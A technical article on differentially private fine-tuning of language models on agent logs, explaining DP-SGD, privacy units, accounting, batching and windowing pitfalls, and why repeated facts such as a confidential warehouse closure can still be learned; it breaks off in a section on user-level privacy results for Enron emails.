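# Differentially private fine-tuning of language models on agent logs, and why it does not stop the learning of repeated facts

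## Agent logs, fine-tuning and the promise of differential privacy

Differentially private fine-tuning adapts a language model to a collection of records while placing a mathematical limit on how much any single record can change the finished model. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published the definition of differential privacy in 2006 for the statistical analysis of databases about people. Machine-learning researchers later applied it to training neural networks, and it is obviously useful to companies that train language models on logs of software agents at work. These logs contain personal and confidential material, and the same business fact can appear in hundreds of records. Differential privacy limits the influence of each record separately, so a model can still learn what hundreds of records have in common.

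### The parts of a trajectory

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2027) describes an agent as a language model running in a loop. When the model's response contains a tool call, such as a database query, ordinary software runs the call and includes the result in the next request to the model. The loop continues until the model returns an answer to the user. A *trajectory* is the full record of one run, and an *agent log* is a collection of trajectories that a company keeps from real use.

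Take an invented wholesaler whose employees use an agent for everyday questions. One of its trajectories has these parts:

| Part | Content in this trajectory | Counts in the training loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The agent serves the wholesaler's staff and may search orders and internal documents | Usually no |
| Request | An employee needs to know which warehouse should ship an order due on 4 July | Usually no |
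| Model message with tool call | A query to the order database | Yes |
| Tool output | The customer's name, home address and telephone number, and the goods ordered | Usually no |
| Model message with tool call | A search of internal documents for the nearest warehouse, Leeds | Yes |
| Tool output | A confidential memo: the Leeds warehouse closes on 30 June | Usually no |
| Final answer | Ship from Doncaster, because Leeds will have closed | Yes |

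*Tool output* means any text that a search engine, database, file system or other program returns to the agent.

Real trajectories are more complicated. As Zheng and Yang point out, each request to the model includes the accumulated context. The memo may therefore be repeated in every later step. Agents can also start subagents, which turns the record into a tree, and one session can contain several user requests. A company therefore has some choice in where to divide its log into trajectories. This choice matters because a privacy guarantee has to be defined for a countable unit.

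### Why companies train on logs, and what comes along

Developers usually train on agent logs because the logs record realistic use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers can simulate a computer fairly faithfully but struggle to simulate the person using it. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions to its work. The company reports that in a live comparison, the rate at which the agent's edits persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards, so these figures are weak evidence about the gains from supervised fine-tuning, the method described below.

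Other companies have made the same choice. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April the code-hosting company would train on interaction data from users of the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of its assistant Copilot, unless they opted out. To justify the change, GitHub said that after it trained on data from Microsoft employees, users accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in multiple programming languages, but it gave no numbers. The supply of such data is growing quickly. Zheng and Yang report that agents' token consumption on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, grew roughly 14-fold between February and August 2026.

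Some evidence suggests that tool traffic is worth keeping in the training text. In *Trajectory Supervision for Continual Tool-Use Learning in LLMs*, B, Chatterjee and Bhatta (2026) fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model in two ways to predict an agent's next tool call. The model got 39.2% of calls exactly right when earlier calls and responses were removed, and 56.9% when they were kept. This was a student pilot with one random seed, and the fuller version saw 25% more training tokens. The stripped version was also tested without the earlier calls and responses, so part of the gap may come from missing information at test time rather than worse training. Even so, a result like this will make developers hesitate to delete tool outputs before training.

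The data that comes with them can be sensitive. GitHub's list of usable data includes inputs, accepted outputs, code around the cursor, comments, file names and repository structure. The company excludes private repositories "at rest", but code that Copilot processes while someone is working in a private repository can enter training. Anthropic keeps new or resumed chats and coding sessions for five years if the user allows training, and uses automated processes, among other tools, to filter or obfuscate sensitive data. A filter can catch a telephone number but will have a harder time with the memo about Leeds, which contains nothing that looks like personal data.

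In the wholesaler's trajectory, the customer's address should stay out of the weights because it is personal data. The memo should stay out because it is confidential. The document store can check who is asking before it shows the memo, but anyone who can prompt the model can draw on its weights. Even if the closing date were not secret, it should stay out because the agent was meant to look it up each time. Management may postpone the closure, and a model that has learned the old date may give it without checking.

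*Absorption*, the outcome to avoid, here means that a model can recall a fact in the training logs from its weights, with no tool and no source text in the prompt. Copying the date out of a memo in the context does not count as absorption.

Suppose the wholesaler's log holds 100,000 trajectories from 5,000 users, 20 from each. In 400 of these trajectories, belonging to 150 users, a tool returned text saying that the Leeds warehouse closes on 30 June. The wording varies because some searches found the memo and others found a site list or a calendar entry. The closing date is a *repeated fact*, present in 0.4% of the trajectories and in the records of 3% of the users. The customer's home address appears in only one trajectory.

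### Fine-tuning on a trajectory

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on examples of the output it should produce. With agent logs, developers often keep the trajectories that ended in success and train the model to reproduce them token by token. Write a trajectory as tokens z₁, …, z_T. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L(θ) = − Σₜ mₜ · log p_θ(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

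Here θ is the model's weights, and p_θ is the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token given everything before it. mₜ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest. Each training step moves θ in a direction that makes the counted tokens more probable.

Setting mₜ to 0 for chosen tokens is called *loss masking*. Developers typically mask everything except the model's own messages, because the agent has to learn to query a database, not to predict what it returns. Masking does not guarantee privacy. The memo never counts in the loss, but the model still reads it while predicting the rest, so it affects the updates to the weights, as Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. In the trajectory above, the final answer, which is not masked, also repeats the closing of Leeds. Training may then teach the model the fact, or only teach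 it to copy from a memo when one is present. Schwarzschild and colleagues separate these possibilities by removing the secret from the input at test time.

Many developers fine-tune a model without changing most of its weights. One method, *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, U and V, so that the model computes with W + UV. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the shared narrow dimension of U and V) of 32, the rank that B and colleagues used, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. This saves memory and computation, but U and V can still store facts, and LoRA alone provides no privacy guarantee.

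### What the definition says

Differential privacy compares two training runs that differ in one unit of data. Two datasets are *neighbouring* if adding or removing a single unit turns one into the other. The *privacy unit* is whatever the definition adds or removes: a sequence of tokens, a trajectory, a task, a user. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible trained models,

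Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For any outcome of training, the probability with the unit in the data is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus δ. The same limit holds with the two datasets swapped. The probabilities come from randomness in the training procedure. In DP-SGD, the usual algorithm, the randomness is in how the data is sampled and in the noise added to each update.

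With ε = 1 the factor is e, about 2.7. Suppose the outcome is a model that completes the customer's name with her home address, and that training without her trajectory produces such a model by chance with a probability of one in a million. With her trajectory in the log and δ at one in a million, the probability can rise to at most 3.7 in a million. If it were 20% without her trajectory, the bound would allow about 54% with it. The factor grows quickly with ε, from about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 to nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. The inequality also allows an outcome that is already 99% probable without her trajectory to stay 99% probable with it.

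The δ term relaxes the privacy guarantee slightly and must be very small. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, a standard textbook, warn against values near one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition at that value. For the wholesaler's 100,000 trajectories, δ should therefore be well below 10⁻⁵.

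The protection comes from randomness, as an old survey technique shows. Participants are asked whether they have done something illegal, and each tosses a coin before answering. If it lands tails, she tells the truth. If it lands heads, she tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The probability of a "yes" is then 3/4 if the truth is yes and 1/4 if it is no. The ratio is 3, so the procedure satisfies the definition with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0. The technique is designed so that one answer proves little about a participant, but the average over thousands of answers still shows how common the behaviour is.

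The guarantee still holds after anything people later do with the model alone, a property called *post-processing*. The wholesaler can sample a million answers from the model, compress its weights or train it further on public text, and the same ε and δ apply as long as nobody goes back to the private data. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) explains that fresh access to private data calls for a separate check of the total privacy loss. A second round of fine-tuning on the same log would need this check. The guarantee covers only the weights, so an agent that can still open the memo through its search tool can also reveal it. The guarantee also does not hide the logs from the engineers who run the training.

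The definition leaves the unit open, so the same ε can describe very different protection. Early work on private machine learning mostly used *example-level privacy*, which protects one training record. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017), McMahan, Ramage and colleagues considered this too weak for text from phone keyboards, because one person contributes thousands of examples and may type the same sensitive phrase several times. They instead used *user-level privacy*, which protects everything one user contributed. For the wholesaler's 100,000 trajectories, a neighbouring dataset lacks one trajectory under trajectory-level privacy and all 20 of one employee's trajectories under user-level privacy. Dwork and Roth give the example of a film recommender that protects single ratings, which can hide that someone watched a particular western without hiding that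 the person likes westerns a lot.

### Hiding participation and keeping a fact out of the model

People who ask for a private model may want to prevent anyone from using it to tell whether a given person's data was in the training set, or to extract details that only that person's data contained. Or they may want the model not to contain some piece of information at all. Differential privacy is designed for the first goal. It keeps a fact out of the model only when the fact depends on a single unit of the training data, such as one person's logs.

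Dwork and Roth illustrate the difference with a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer reads the study and raises the premium of a smoker who took part. The study has harmed him, and the insurer now knows more about his health, but both would have happened if he had not taken part, so in their view the study has not leaked his information. They also explain why no useful analysis could promise more. Someone who believes that everybody has two left feet will change his mind about every individual after seeing almost any database of feet, and a rule that forbade such changes of mind would forbid learning from data.

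The closing of the Leeds warehouse is like the link between smoking and cancer. Removing one of the 400 trajectories leaves 399, and removing one user leaves at least 380, since no user accounts for more than 20. If 380 occurrences are enough for the model to learn the date, then models trained on either neighbouring dataset can recite it without violating the inequality. User-level privacy hides whether a particular employee was among the 150. The customer's address, by contrast, appears in only one trajectory, so removing that trajectory removes the address from the log.

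*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) presents a 1-billion-parameter Google model trained from scratch with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where the unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 consecutive tokens. Sinha and McKenna write that the model essentially has not learned a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but will in general be able to supply it if many sequences contain relevant information. McMahan and colleagues made the stronger claim that differential privacy "rules out memorization of sensitive information". With users as the unit and a small ε, that is a fair description for a password that one person typed, but not for a sentence that appears in 150 people's records.

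A privacy definition can also protect the fact itself. Lin and colleagues contrast participation privacy, which varies one person's contribution to a group, with guarantees that vary a single fact within one person's history. For the wholesaler's whole log, a guarantee for the fact would have to compare datasets that differ in up to 400 trajectories at once. A guarantee for single trajectories becomes far weaker when extended to a group that large.

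## How one private training step treats a trajectory

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) changes ordinary training by limiting the length of each record's gradient and adding random noise to the sum of the gradients. A *gradient* is a list of numbers, one for each trained weight, that gives the direction in which a record's loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. Abadi and colleagues adapted DP-SGD to neural networks in 2016, and it is still the standard method.

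The privacy guarantee covers whatever the algorithm treats as one record. To protect whole trajectories, a developer must therefore keep each trajectory as one record throughout the pipeline, including when the software splits text and fills batches.

### The operations in order

Here, each of the n = 100,000 trajectories in the wholesaler's log counts as one record. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) divides a training step into sampling, clipping, noisy aggregation and updating.

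The training program starts by drawing a batch. Under *Poisson sampling*, it includes each trajectory independently with probability q, the sampling rate. With q = 0.01 and a dataset of 100,000 trajectories, a batch holds 1,000 trajectories on average, with a standard deviation of about 31.

For each trajectory i in the batch, the program computes a gradient of its own:

gᵢ = ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

Here ℓᵢ is the masked loss from the previous section, applied to the whole trajectory. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) uses this kind of loss for its 30,395 tool-use demonstrations.

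The program then clips each gradient to the clipping norm C:

ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If C = 1 and the gradient has length 8, clipping divides every entry by 8. A gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is. Clipping preserves the gradient's direction and limits the influence of the whole trajectory to at most C, including that of tool outputs that loss masking leaves out of the loss.

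Next, the program adds up the clipped gradients, adds noise and divides by the expected batch size:

ĝ = (Σᵢ ḡᵢ + z) / (qn), with z drawn from N(0, σ²C²I)

The vector z holds an independent, normally distributed random number for each trained weight, with standard deviation σC. With C = 1 and 1,000 records per batch, the noise in each coordinate of the average has standard deviation σ/1,000. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scalable DP-SGD* that the divisor must be the expected batch size, not the number of records actually drawn. Otherwise the presence of one trajectory would slightly change the weight given to all the others.

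Finally, the optimiser updates the weights, for example by θ ← θ − η·ĝ, where η is the learning rate. Developers can use Adam or another optimiser without loss of privacy, because the optimiser receives only the noisy average and its update is post-processing.

In this example, a single trajectory can move the average by at most 1/1,000. With σ = 1, the noise along any one direction is the same size, so it can hide that trajectory's effect. If all 1,000 clipped gradients pointed the same way, their average would have length 1, a thousand times the noise in that direction. DP-SGD can learn useful patterns because they recur across records and their gradients add up.

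The choice of C affects how well the model learns. If C is far above the usual gradient length, the program adds more noise than it needs to. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, got their best results with a C so small that it clipped almost every gradient throughout training. Each record then contributes a vector of the same length, so a run with fifty tool calls has no more influence on the weights than a run with two.

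### From q, σ and T to ε and δ

A program called a *privacy accountant* calculates the guarantee for the whole training run from the sampling rate q, the noise multiplier σ and the number of steps T. It does not need C. Removing one trajectory changes the sum of clipped gradients by a vector of length at most C, and the noise has standard deviation σC, so the ratio of the largest possible change to the noise's standard deviation is 1/σ for any C.

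Only the direction of the shift matters for telling the two datasets apart, so the accountant can treat a step as a comparison of two distributions on a line, as Zhao and colleagues show:

- without the trajectory: N(0, σ²)
- with the trajectory: (1 − q) · N(0, σ²) + q · N(1, σ²)

The second distribution is a mixture because the program leaves the trajectory out of most batches. With q = 0.01, it does so 99% of the time, and in those cases the two distributions are identical. This is why random sampling strengthens the guarantee so much.

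For each possible result of a step, the accountant takes the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. This quantity is the *privacy loss*, and it adds up over the T steps. Write P for the combined results of all steps with the trajectory in the log and Q for the results without it. For a chosen ε, the accountant finds the largest value, over all sets S of results, of

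P(S) − e^ε · Q(S)

It then repeats the calculation with P and Q swapped and takes the larger result as δ. In practice, a developer fixes q, T, ε and δ, then searches for the smallest σ that satisfies them.

Two published configurations show how much σ depends on the other settings. In *SYNAPSE*, Chakraborty and Gupta (2026) trained a small model to write example requests for tools. Sinha and McKenna's VaultGemma was trained on web-scale text. The table gives the accounting targets for both.

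| | Chakraborty and Gupta | Sinha and McKenna |
|---|---|---|
| Protected record | One request with the tools that served it | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Expected batch size | 128 | 517,989 |
| Sampling rate q | 3.0% | About 0.004% |
| Steps T | 673 | 100,000 |
| Noise multiplier σ | 1.94 | 0.614 |
| ε | 2 | 2 |
| δ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The sampling rate for VaultGemma is an estimate based on the 13 trillion tokens in its training data. Its training took about 150 times as many steps as the 673-step run, with a third of the noise multiplier, but still reached ε = 2 because each sequence was very unlikely to enter any one batch. The wholesaler could use the shorter run's σ = 1.94 and 673 steps for its own log. Its sampling rate would be 1% instead of that run's 3%, so each trajectory would have ε of at most 2 at the same δ, and training would use each trajectory 6.7 times on average.

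Raising q can also reduce the noise in the average. A larger batch needs a larger σ for the same ε, but the program then divides the noise by a larger number. Li and colleagues found that with the number of steps fixed, σ/q falls as the batch grows, although larger batches take more computation.

Different accountants can give different values of ε for the same run. Rényi accounting tracks a summary of the privacy loss that is easy to add up over steps, while numerical accountants track its whole distribution and usually give a tighter bound. For one of Li and colleagues' GPT-2 fine-tuning runs, the Rényi method gave ε = 3 and a numerical method gave 2.75.

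Privacy accounting assumes that an attacker can see the noisy average from every step, which is more than a user of the finished model would see. It also assumes that the noise is secret and that nobody chose the settings by looking at the private data. A developer who tests settings on the logs and then trains the final model on them has to include both runs in the accounting. Chakraborty and Gupta note that one calibration run before the released one doubles ε and δ.

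### Batches from a shuffled log

Most training software shuffles the data, splits it into batches of equal size and goes through them in order, instead of using Poisson sampling. Every trajectory then appears exactly once in each pass. This method is convenient because graphics processors and compilers work best with fixed batch sizes, and the software does not have to fetch random records from a large file.

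With shuffling, however, the accountant's calculation no longer applies. Poisson sampling draws each batch independently, so a trajectory may appear several times in a stretch of training or not at all. With shuffling, an attacker who knows that a trajectory was in one batch of a pass also knows that it was in none of the others. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) found that most DP-SGD implementations shuffle in some form. The PyTorch library Opacus is a rare exception, offering Poisson sampling as an option. Developers have nonetheless commonly reported ε as if they had used Poisson sampling. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) still bases its main analysis on shuffling because it matches practical implementations.

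Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured how much this shortcut can weaken privacy. They trained models many times, with or without a chosen record, and had an attacker guess each time whether the record was there. An (ε, δ) guarantee limits how rarely such an attacker can be wrong, so the attacker's error rates give a lower bound on the true ε. For a small image classifier with a claimed ε of 1.0, the lower bound was 3.46 with batches of 100 records. With batches of 1,000 it was only 0.96, which is consistent with the claim but does not prove it.

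The largest gaps in their experiments were about fourfold. Less careful forms of shuffling had gaps of up to tenfold. One variant, which forms the batches first and then shuffles their order, had a claimed ε of 0.1 but an actual ε of at least 1.0. These tests assumed strong attackers who could insert gradients of their own design into training. A company with large batches may therefore face a smaller practical risk than these figures suggest, but it still cannot report an ε that it has not proved.

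Chua and colleagues make the repair with fairly little overhead by keeping Poisson sampling but setting a maximum batch size. If the program draws fewer records than the maximum, it fills the batch with dummy records of zero weight. If it draws more, it discards the excess at random, and the privacy accountant adds a small correction for the discarded records. The wholesaler's batches have a mean of 1,000 records and a standard deviation of 31, so they would almost never exceed a maximum of 1,200.

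In their experiments, models trained with Poisson sampling and with shuffling performed about equally well at the same σ. Sinha and McKenna later built this method into VaultGemma's data loader, where padding took up less than 2% of the batch.

### Cutting a long run into windows

A trajectory may be far longer than the sequences developers prefer for training. VaultGemma's developers chose 1,024 tokens because short sequences need less computation, which left room for the large batches that private training needs. An agent run of 30,000 tokens fills 30 such windows, the last one only in part. If the training program samples and clips each window separately, the privacy guarantee applies to each window as a separate record, although the company may believe it applies to the whole run.

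In a step that draws all 30 windows, the run can move the sum by 30C, although the noise is calibrated only for C. Zhao and colleagues state a general rule for extending a guarantee from one record to k records, which replaces ε with kε and multiplies δ by up to k · e^((k−1)ε). For k = 30 and ε = 2 per window, the probability ratio may grow to e⁶⁰, about 10²⁶. The new δ is above 1 for any realistic starting value, so the rule no longer guarantees anything for the run. A privacy accountant could calculate the joint effect of the 30 windows more carefully, but the result would still be far weaker than ε = 2.

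Protecting windows instead of trajectories reduces the noise and computation in each step, but the reported ε, though correct, then applies to a unit that no employee or customer has any reason to care about. If all of the wholesaler's runs had 30,000 tokens, its log would contain 3 million windows. A batch of 1,000 windows would have a sampling rate of 1 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a batch of 1,000 trajectories. The accountant would then allow a smaller σ for the same ε, and each step would process a thirtieth as much text.

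Agent logs make this worse if they store every request with its accumulated context, because the Leeds memo may then appear in ten windows of the same run. If privacy is applied per window, a single search can therefore make the memo a repeated fact. VaultGemma's data mixture also includes some documents up to seven times, and Sinha and McKenna state that repeated sequences count as separate privacy units.

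The repair is to add up the gradients of all the windows and clip the total once:

Gᵢ = gᵢ,₁ + gᵢ,₂ + … + gᵢ,₃₀

ḡᵢ = Gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖Gᵢ‖)

The sampling also has to change, so that the program draws either the whole trajectory or none of it. The program can process the windows one at a time, add up their gradients in a buffer, clip the sum and add it to the batch total. It cannot calculate the length of the sum from the lengths of the individual gradients, because two gradients of length 3 can add up to any length from 0 to 6.

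Clipping once per trajectory gives a weaker learning signal than clipping each window's gradient. Suppose that C is 1 and that the trajectory's 30 gradients each have length 2 and point the same way. Window-level clipping halves each gradient, so the trajectory contributes a total length of 30. Trajectory-level clipping scales the sum of the gradients from length 60 down to 1.

Researchers have also clipped once per record for other kinds of data. Zhao and colleagues study reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt and a program scores them. Clipping each of G answers separately would let one prompt have an influence of up to G·C, so they combine the answers' losses into one gradient and clip it once. Their ε therefore does not depend on the number of answers. Chakraborty and Gupta do the same for requests served by several tools. A record with up to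 eight tools gives up to eight training examples, and they add up the examples' gradients before clipping. The method can also treat all of a user's trajectories as one record, but this loses more signal.

Work on *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains a decision-making system on recorded sequences of states and actions, also distinguishes between protecting part of a trajectory and protecting all of it. *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws each recorded trajectory with probability q and clips the update that comes from it, and calls this step essential for trajectory-level privacy. *PrivORL* (2025) generates synthetic data for this kind of training. One version protects single transitions and another protects whole trajectories. The trajectory version splits long recordings into fragments, as language-model pipelines split long text into windows.

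Cutting a trajectory into windows removes context, and summing the windows' gradients does not restore it. The wholesaler's final answer may be in the last window while the memo about Leeds is in an earlier one. Without the memo to copy from, the model has to predict that Leeds will have closed. This may push it towards storing the fact.

### Packing several runs into one sequence

Short runs cause the opposite problem, because training software often *packs* several texts into one sequence to avoid wasting computation on padding. VaultGemma's pipeline can put several documents into one 1,024-token sequence and can also split one document across several sequences.

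Suppose the software packs three of the wholesaler's short runs into one sequence and clips the sequence's gradient to length C. Removing one run replaces the sequence, rather than deleting it, with one made from the other two runs and whatever fills the gap. The old and new gradients can each have length C and point in opposite directions, so the sum of the clipped gradients can change by 2C.

Ordinary packing can also spread the change much further. If the software joins all trajectories end to end and cuts the result every 1,024 tokens, deleting one trajectory moves every later boundary and may change hundreds of thousands of sequences. A privacy guarantee for one sequence then gives no useful guarantee for a trajectory.

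The simplest solution is to give each trajectory its own sequences and accept some padding. Packing windows from the same trajectory together is also harmless, provided the program still clips their total gradient once. Developers who want to pack different trajectories together for speed would have to prevent the model from attending across the boundaries and compute a separate gradient for each trajectory. Separating the gradients takes extra work because standard tools for private training usually compute one gradient per row of the batch.

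### Memory for long runs

Ordinary training computes only the total gradient of a batch. DP-SGD needs the length of each trajectory's gradient to clip it, and a simple implementation stores all of these gradients at once. For a model with a billion weights at four bytes each, each gradient takes 4 gigabytes. Processing one trajectory at a time avoids storing them all but makes poor use of the hardware.

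Faster methods first find the length of each gradient and then multiply each record's loss by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). A second backward pass through the network gives the sum of the clipped gradients directly. *Fast gradient clipping* finds the lengths by building each record's gradient for one layer at a time. *Ghost clipping*, which Li and colleagues developed for language models, avoids building even that. For a linear layer with inputs a₁, …, a_T at the T token positions and error signals e₁, …, e_T at its outputs, the squared length of the gradient is

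Σₛ Σₜ (aₛ · aₜ)(eₛ · eₜ)

The program only needs the products between pairs of positions. This saves a lot of memory for short texts, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length.

*Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the length from a small number of random projections, about 32 in its experiments. Its formulas give the following amounts of extra storage for one trajectory and one 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix.

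| Method | Numbers stored for 1,024 tokens | Numbers stored for 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient clipping | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| Ghost clipping | 2.1 million | 1.8 billion |
| Randomised clipping | 0.16 million | 1.1 million |

At 1,024 tokens, ghost clipping needs an eighth of the storage of fast gradient clipping, but at 30,000 it needs more than 100 times as much. They need equal storage at about 2,900 tokens, a length many agent runs exceed. Ullah and colleagues cite contexts of around 100,000 tokens as a reason for their work. On long-text tasks with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, their method performed as well as exact clipping, with up to 40% less memory and half the computation for the largest linear layer. The method needs its own privacy accounting because a record's contribution can exceed C when its gradient norm is underestimated. The extra noise this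 requires was small in practical settings.

Ghost clipping has another weakness in the many language models that share one matrix between their input and output layers. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) identifies this sharing as a problem for the method. The gradient of the shared matrix is the sum of two parts, and its squared length includes a term for how far those parts align. An implementation that leaves out this term may underestimate the length and clip too little.

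### What LoRA changes

With LoRA, the program computes gradients only for the small added matrices, then clips them and adds noise. It clips each trajectory's gradients for all these matrices together, as one long vector. The accountant's calculation does not change, because q, σ and T do not depend on the number of trained weights.

For the earlier 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA reduces a trajectory's gradient to 262,144 entries, however long the run. This saves enough memory to make it practical to keep a buffer for each trajectory and add up the gradients from its windows. Training still requires storing the model's intermediate results for each window, as in non-private training. LoRA also avoids the problem with shared matrices if the developer leaves the input and output layers frozen.

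LoRA also reduces the total noise. The noise has standard deviation σC in each coordinate, so the typical length of the noise vector is σC√p for p trained weights. In this example, LoRA reduces √p from 4,096 to 512, while the clipped gradient can still have length C. One might therefore expect LoRA to perform much better than full fine-tuning under DP-SGD.

The evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to describe restaurants from tables of data. At ε = 8, full fine-tuning scored 63.2 and LoRA scored 63.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts. The team concluded that the number of trained weights does not explain how well private fine-tuning works. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) also reported good results for both methods, but poor ones for prefix-tuning, which trains a set of vectors placed before the input.

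*DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to LoRA, describing it as an improvement over private training of all weights, though a substantial gap to non-private training remains. For agent logs, LoRA's smaller gradients are the more dependable reason to choose it.

The privacy guarantee does not cover the original weights. If the wholesaler starts from a model already fine-tuned on the same logs without differential privacy, those weights may encode the customer's address, and training the added matrices privately will not remove it.

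### Published work on tool-use logs

As of October 2026, no published work appears to apply DP-SGD to logs of multi-step tool use. The closest is Chakraborty and Gupta's SYNAPSE, which helps agents choose among thousands of tools. They imagine several clinics that share a catalogue of tools but cannot share their patients' requests. The clinics jointly train a generator under DP-SGD to write artificial requests that show how people use each tool. A shared index then matches new requests to these examples.

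Their training set had 4,306 records, and they trained rank-4 LoRA matrices on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. With a total ε of 4, split evenly between the generator and noisy counts of how often each tool was used, the system placed a correct tool among its top five suggestions for 57.2% of test requests. With tool documentation alone, the figure was 32.3%. These results are for one of two text-matching models and for tools that appeared in the training records.

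This is encouraging for private training on data about tool use, but a SYNAPSE record is much simpler than a trajectory. It contains a request and the names of the tools that served it, with no tool outputs, intermediate messages or final answer. The generator takes public documentation as input and learns to produce the request, within a limit of 512 tokens. The experiment therefore did not involve long runs, accumulated context or a confidential memo returned by a search.

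Language models wrote the requests, and the "clinics" were five random divisions of one dataset. The experiments also drew their noise from public seeds so that others could reproduce them. Anyone can use those seeds to regenerate the noise and subtract it, and Chakraborty and Gupta state that the released files carry no privacy guarantee. A company that wanted the guarantee for real trajectories would have to combine secret noise, trajectory-level sampling and one clip per run, and no published result shows how well the resulting agent would work.

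## Protecting all of a user's trajectories, or all attempts at one task

DP-SGD protects each unit of data that the training program samples and clips as a whole. If that unit is a trajectory, an employee with 20 trajectories has each one protected separately, and her protection as a person is much weaker than the reported ε suggests. Developers can enlarge the unit to cover everything one user contributed or, in reinforcement learning, every attempt a model makes at one task. There are fewer of these larger units, so hiding one takes more noise.

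### Two routes to user-level privacy

*Group accounting* keeps ordinary DP-SGD, caps the number of records per user at k, and adds enough noise to hide k records together. *User-wise DP-SGD* samples users instead of records and clips gradients once per user.

| Step | Group accounting | User-wise DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Keep at most k records from each user and discard the rest | Keep all records |
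| Draw a batch | Include each remaining record with probability p | Include each user with probability q, then pick k of that user's records |
| Compute gradients | One for each record | The average over the user's k records |
| Clip to C | Each record's gradient | Each user's average gradient |
| Add noise | Enough to hide k records | Enough to hide one user |

With group accounting, the difficulty lies in working out σ. Removing a user can remove k records, but random sampling rarely draws many of them in the same step. If a user has k records in the dataset, the number X that enters a step follows a binomial distribution, and the accountant can compare

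- without the user: N(0, σ²)
- with the user: N(X, σ²), with X drawn from Binomial(k, p)

If k = 20 and p = 1% for the wholesaler, a step includes none of an employee's trajectories 82% of the time, one 16.5% of the time, and two or more 1.7% of the time. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* that this comparison gives the smallest δ that holds for every loss function. In their calculations, ε grew almost in proportion to k, whereas the general formula for groups made it grow exponentially. Without this result, group accounting would barely be usable for more than a few records per user.

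User-wise DP-SGD uses the same privacy accounting as DP-SGD on single records, with the number of users in place of the number of records. The program can pick different records each time it draws a user, so no records have to be discarded in advance. It can also cut a long trajectory into windows without weakening the guarantee, because all of a user's windows fall inside the same clipped average.

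Which route adds less noise depends on how much a user's records differ. Suppose an employee's 20 trajectories each have a gradient of length 1. The average of these gradients also has length 1 if they all point the same way, but only 1/√20, or about 0.22, if they are at right angles to each other. In the second case, the developer can lower C to that length without clipping anything, and the noise shrinks in proportion.

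A rough calculation for the wholesaler shows how much this matters. It assumes 673 steps of 1,000 trajectories each, ε = 2 and δ = 9 × 10⁻⁷. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient.

| Drawn in each step | q | σ | Noise if a user's gradients agree | Noise if they are at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users, 1 trajectory each | 20% | About 12 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
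| 50 users, 20 trajectories each | 1% | About 1 | 0.020 | 0.0045 |

Group accounting with k = 20 gives a result close to the first row, because an employee's expected number of trajectories per step is 0.2 in both cases. Protecting single trajectories would require noise of only about 0.001. Protecting users instead therefore requires 4 to 20 times as much noise at this company, depending on the batch and on how varied its employees' work is. An employee who asks the agent about stock levels every morning contributes 20 similar gradients, and averaging them does little to reduce the noise.

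### First results on emails

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the two routes in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, using emails from the energy company Enron and treating each sender as a user. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a model with about 125 million weights, using LoRA at rank 32. The training set had 240,173 emails, with a mean of 13.2 per sender, a median of 2 and a maximum of 5,049. Agent logs are likely to be similarly uneven, unlike the wholesaler example, in which every user has 20 trajectories.

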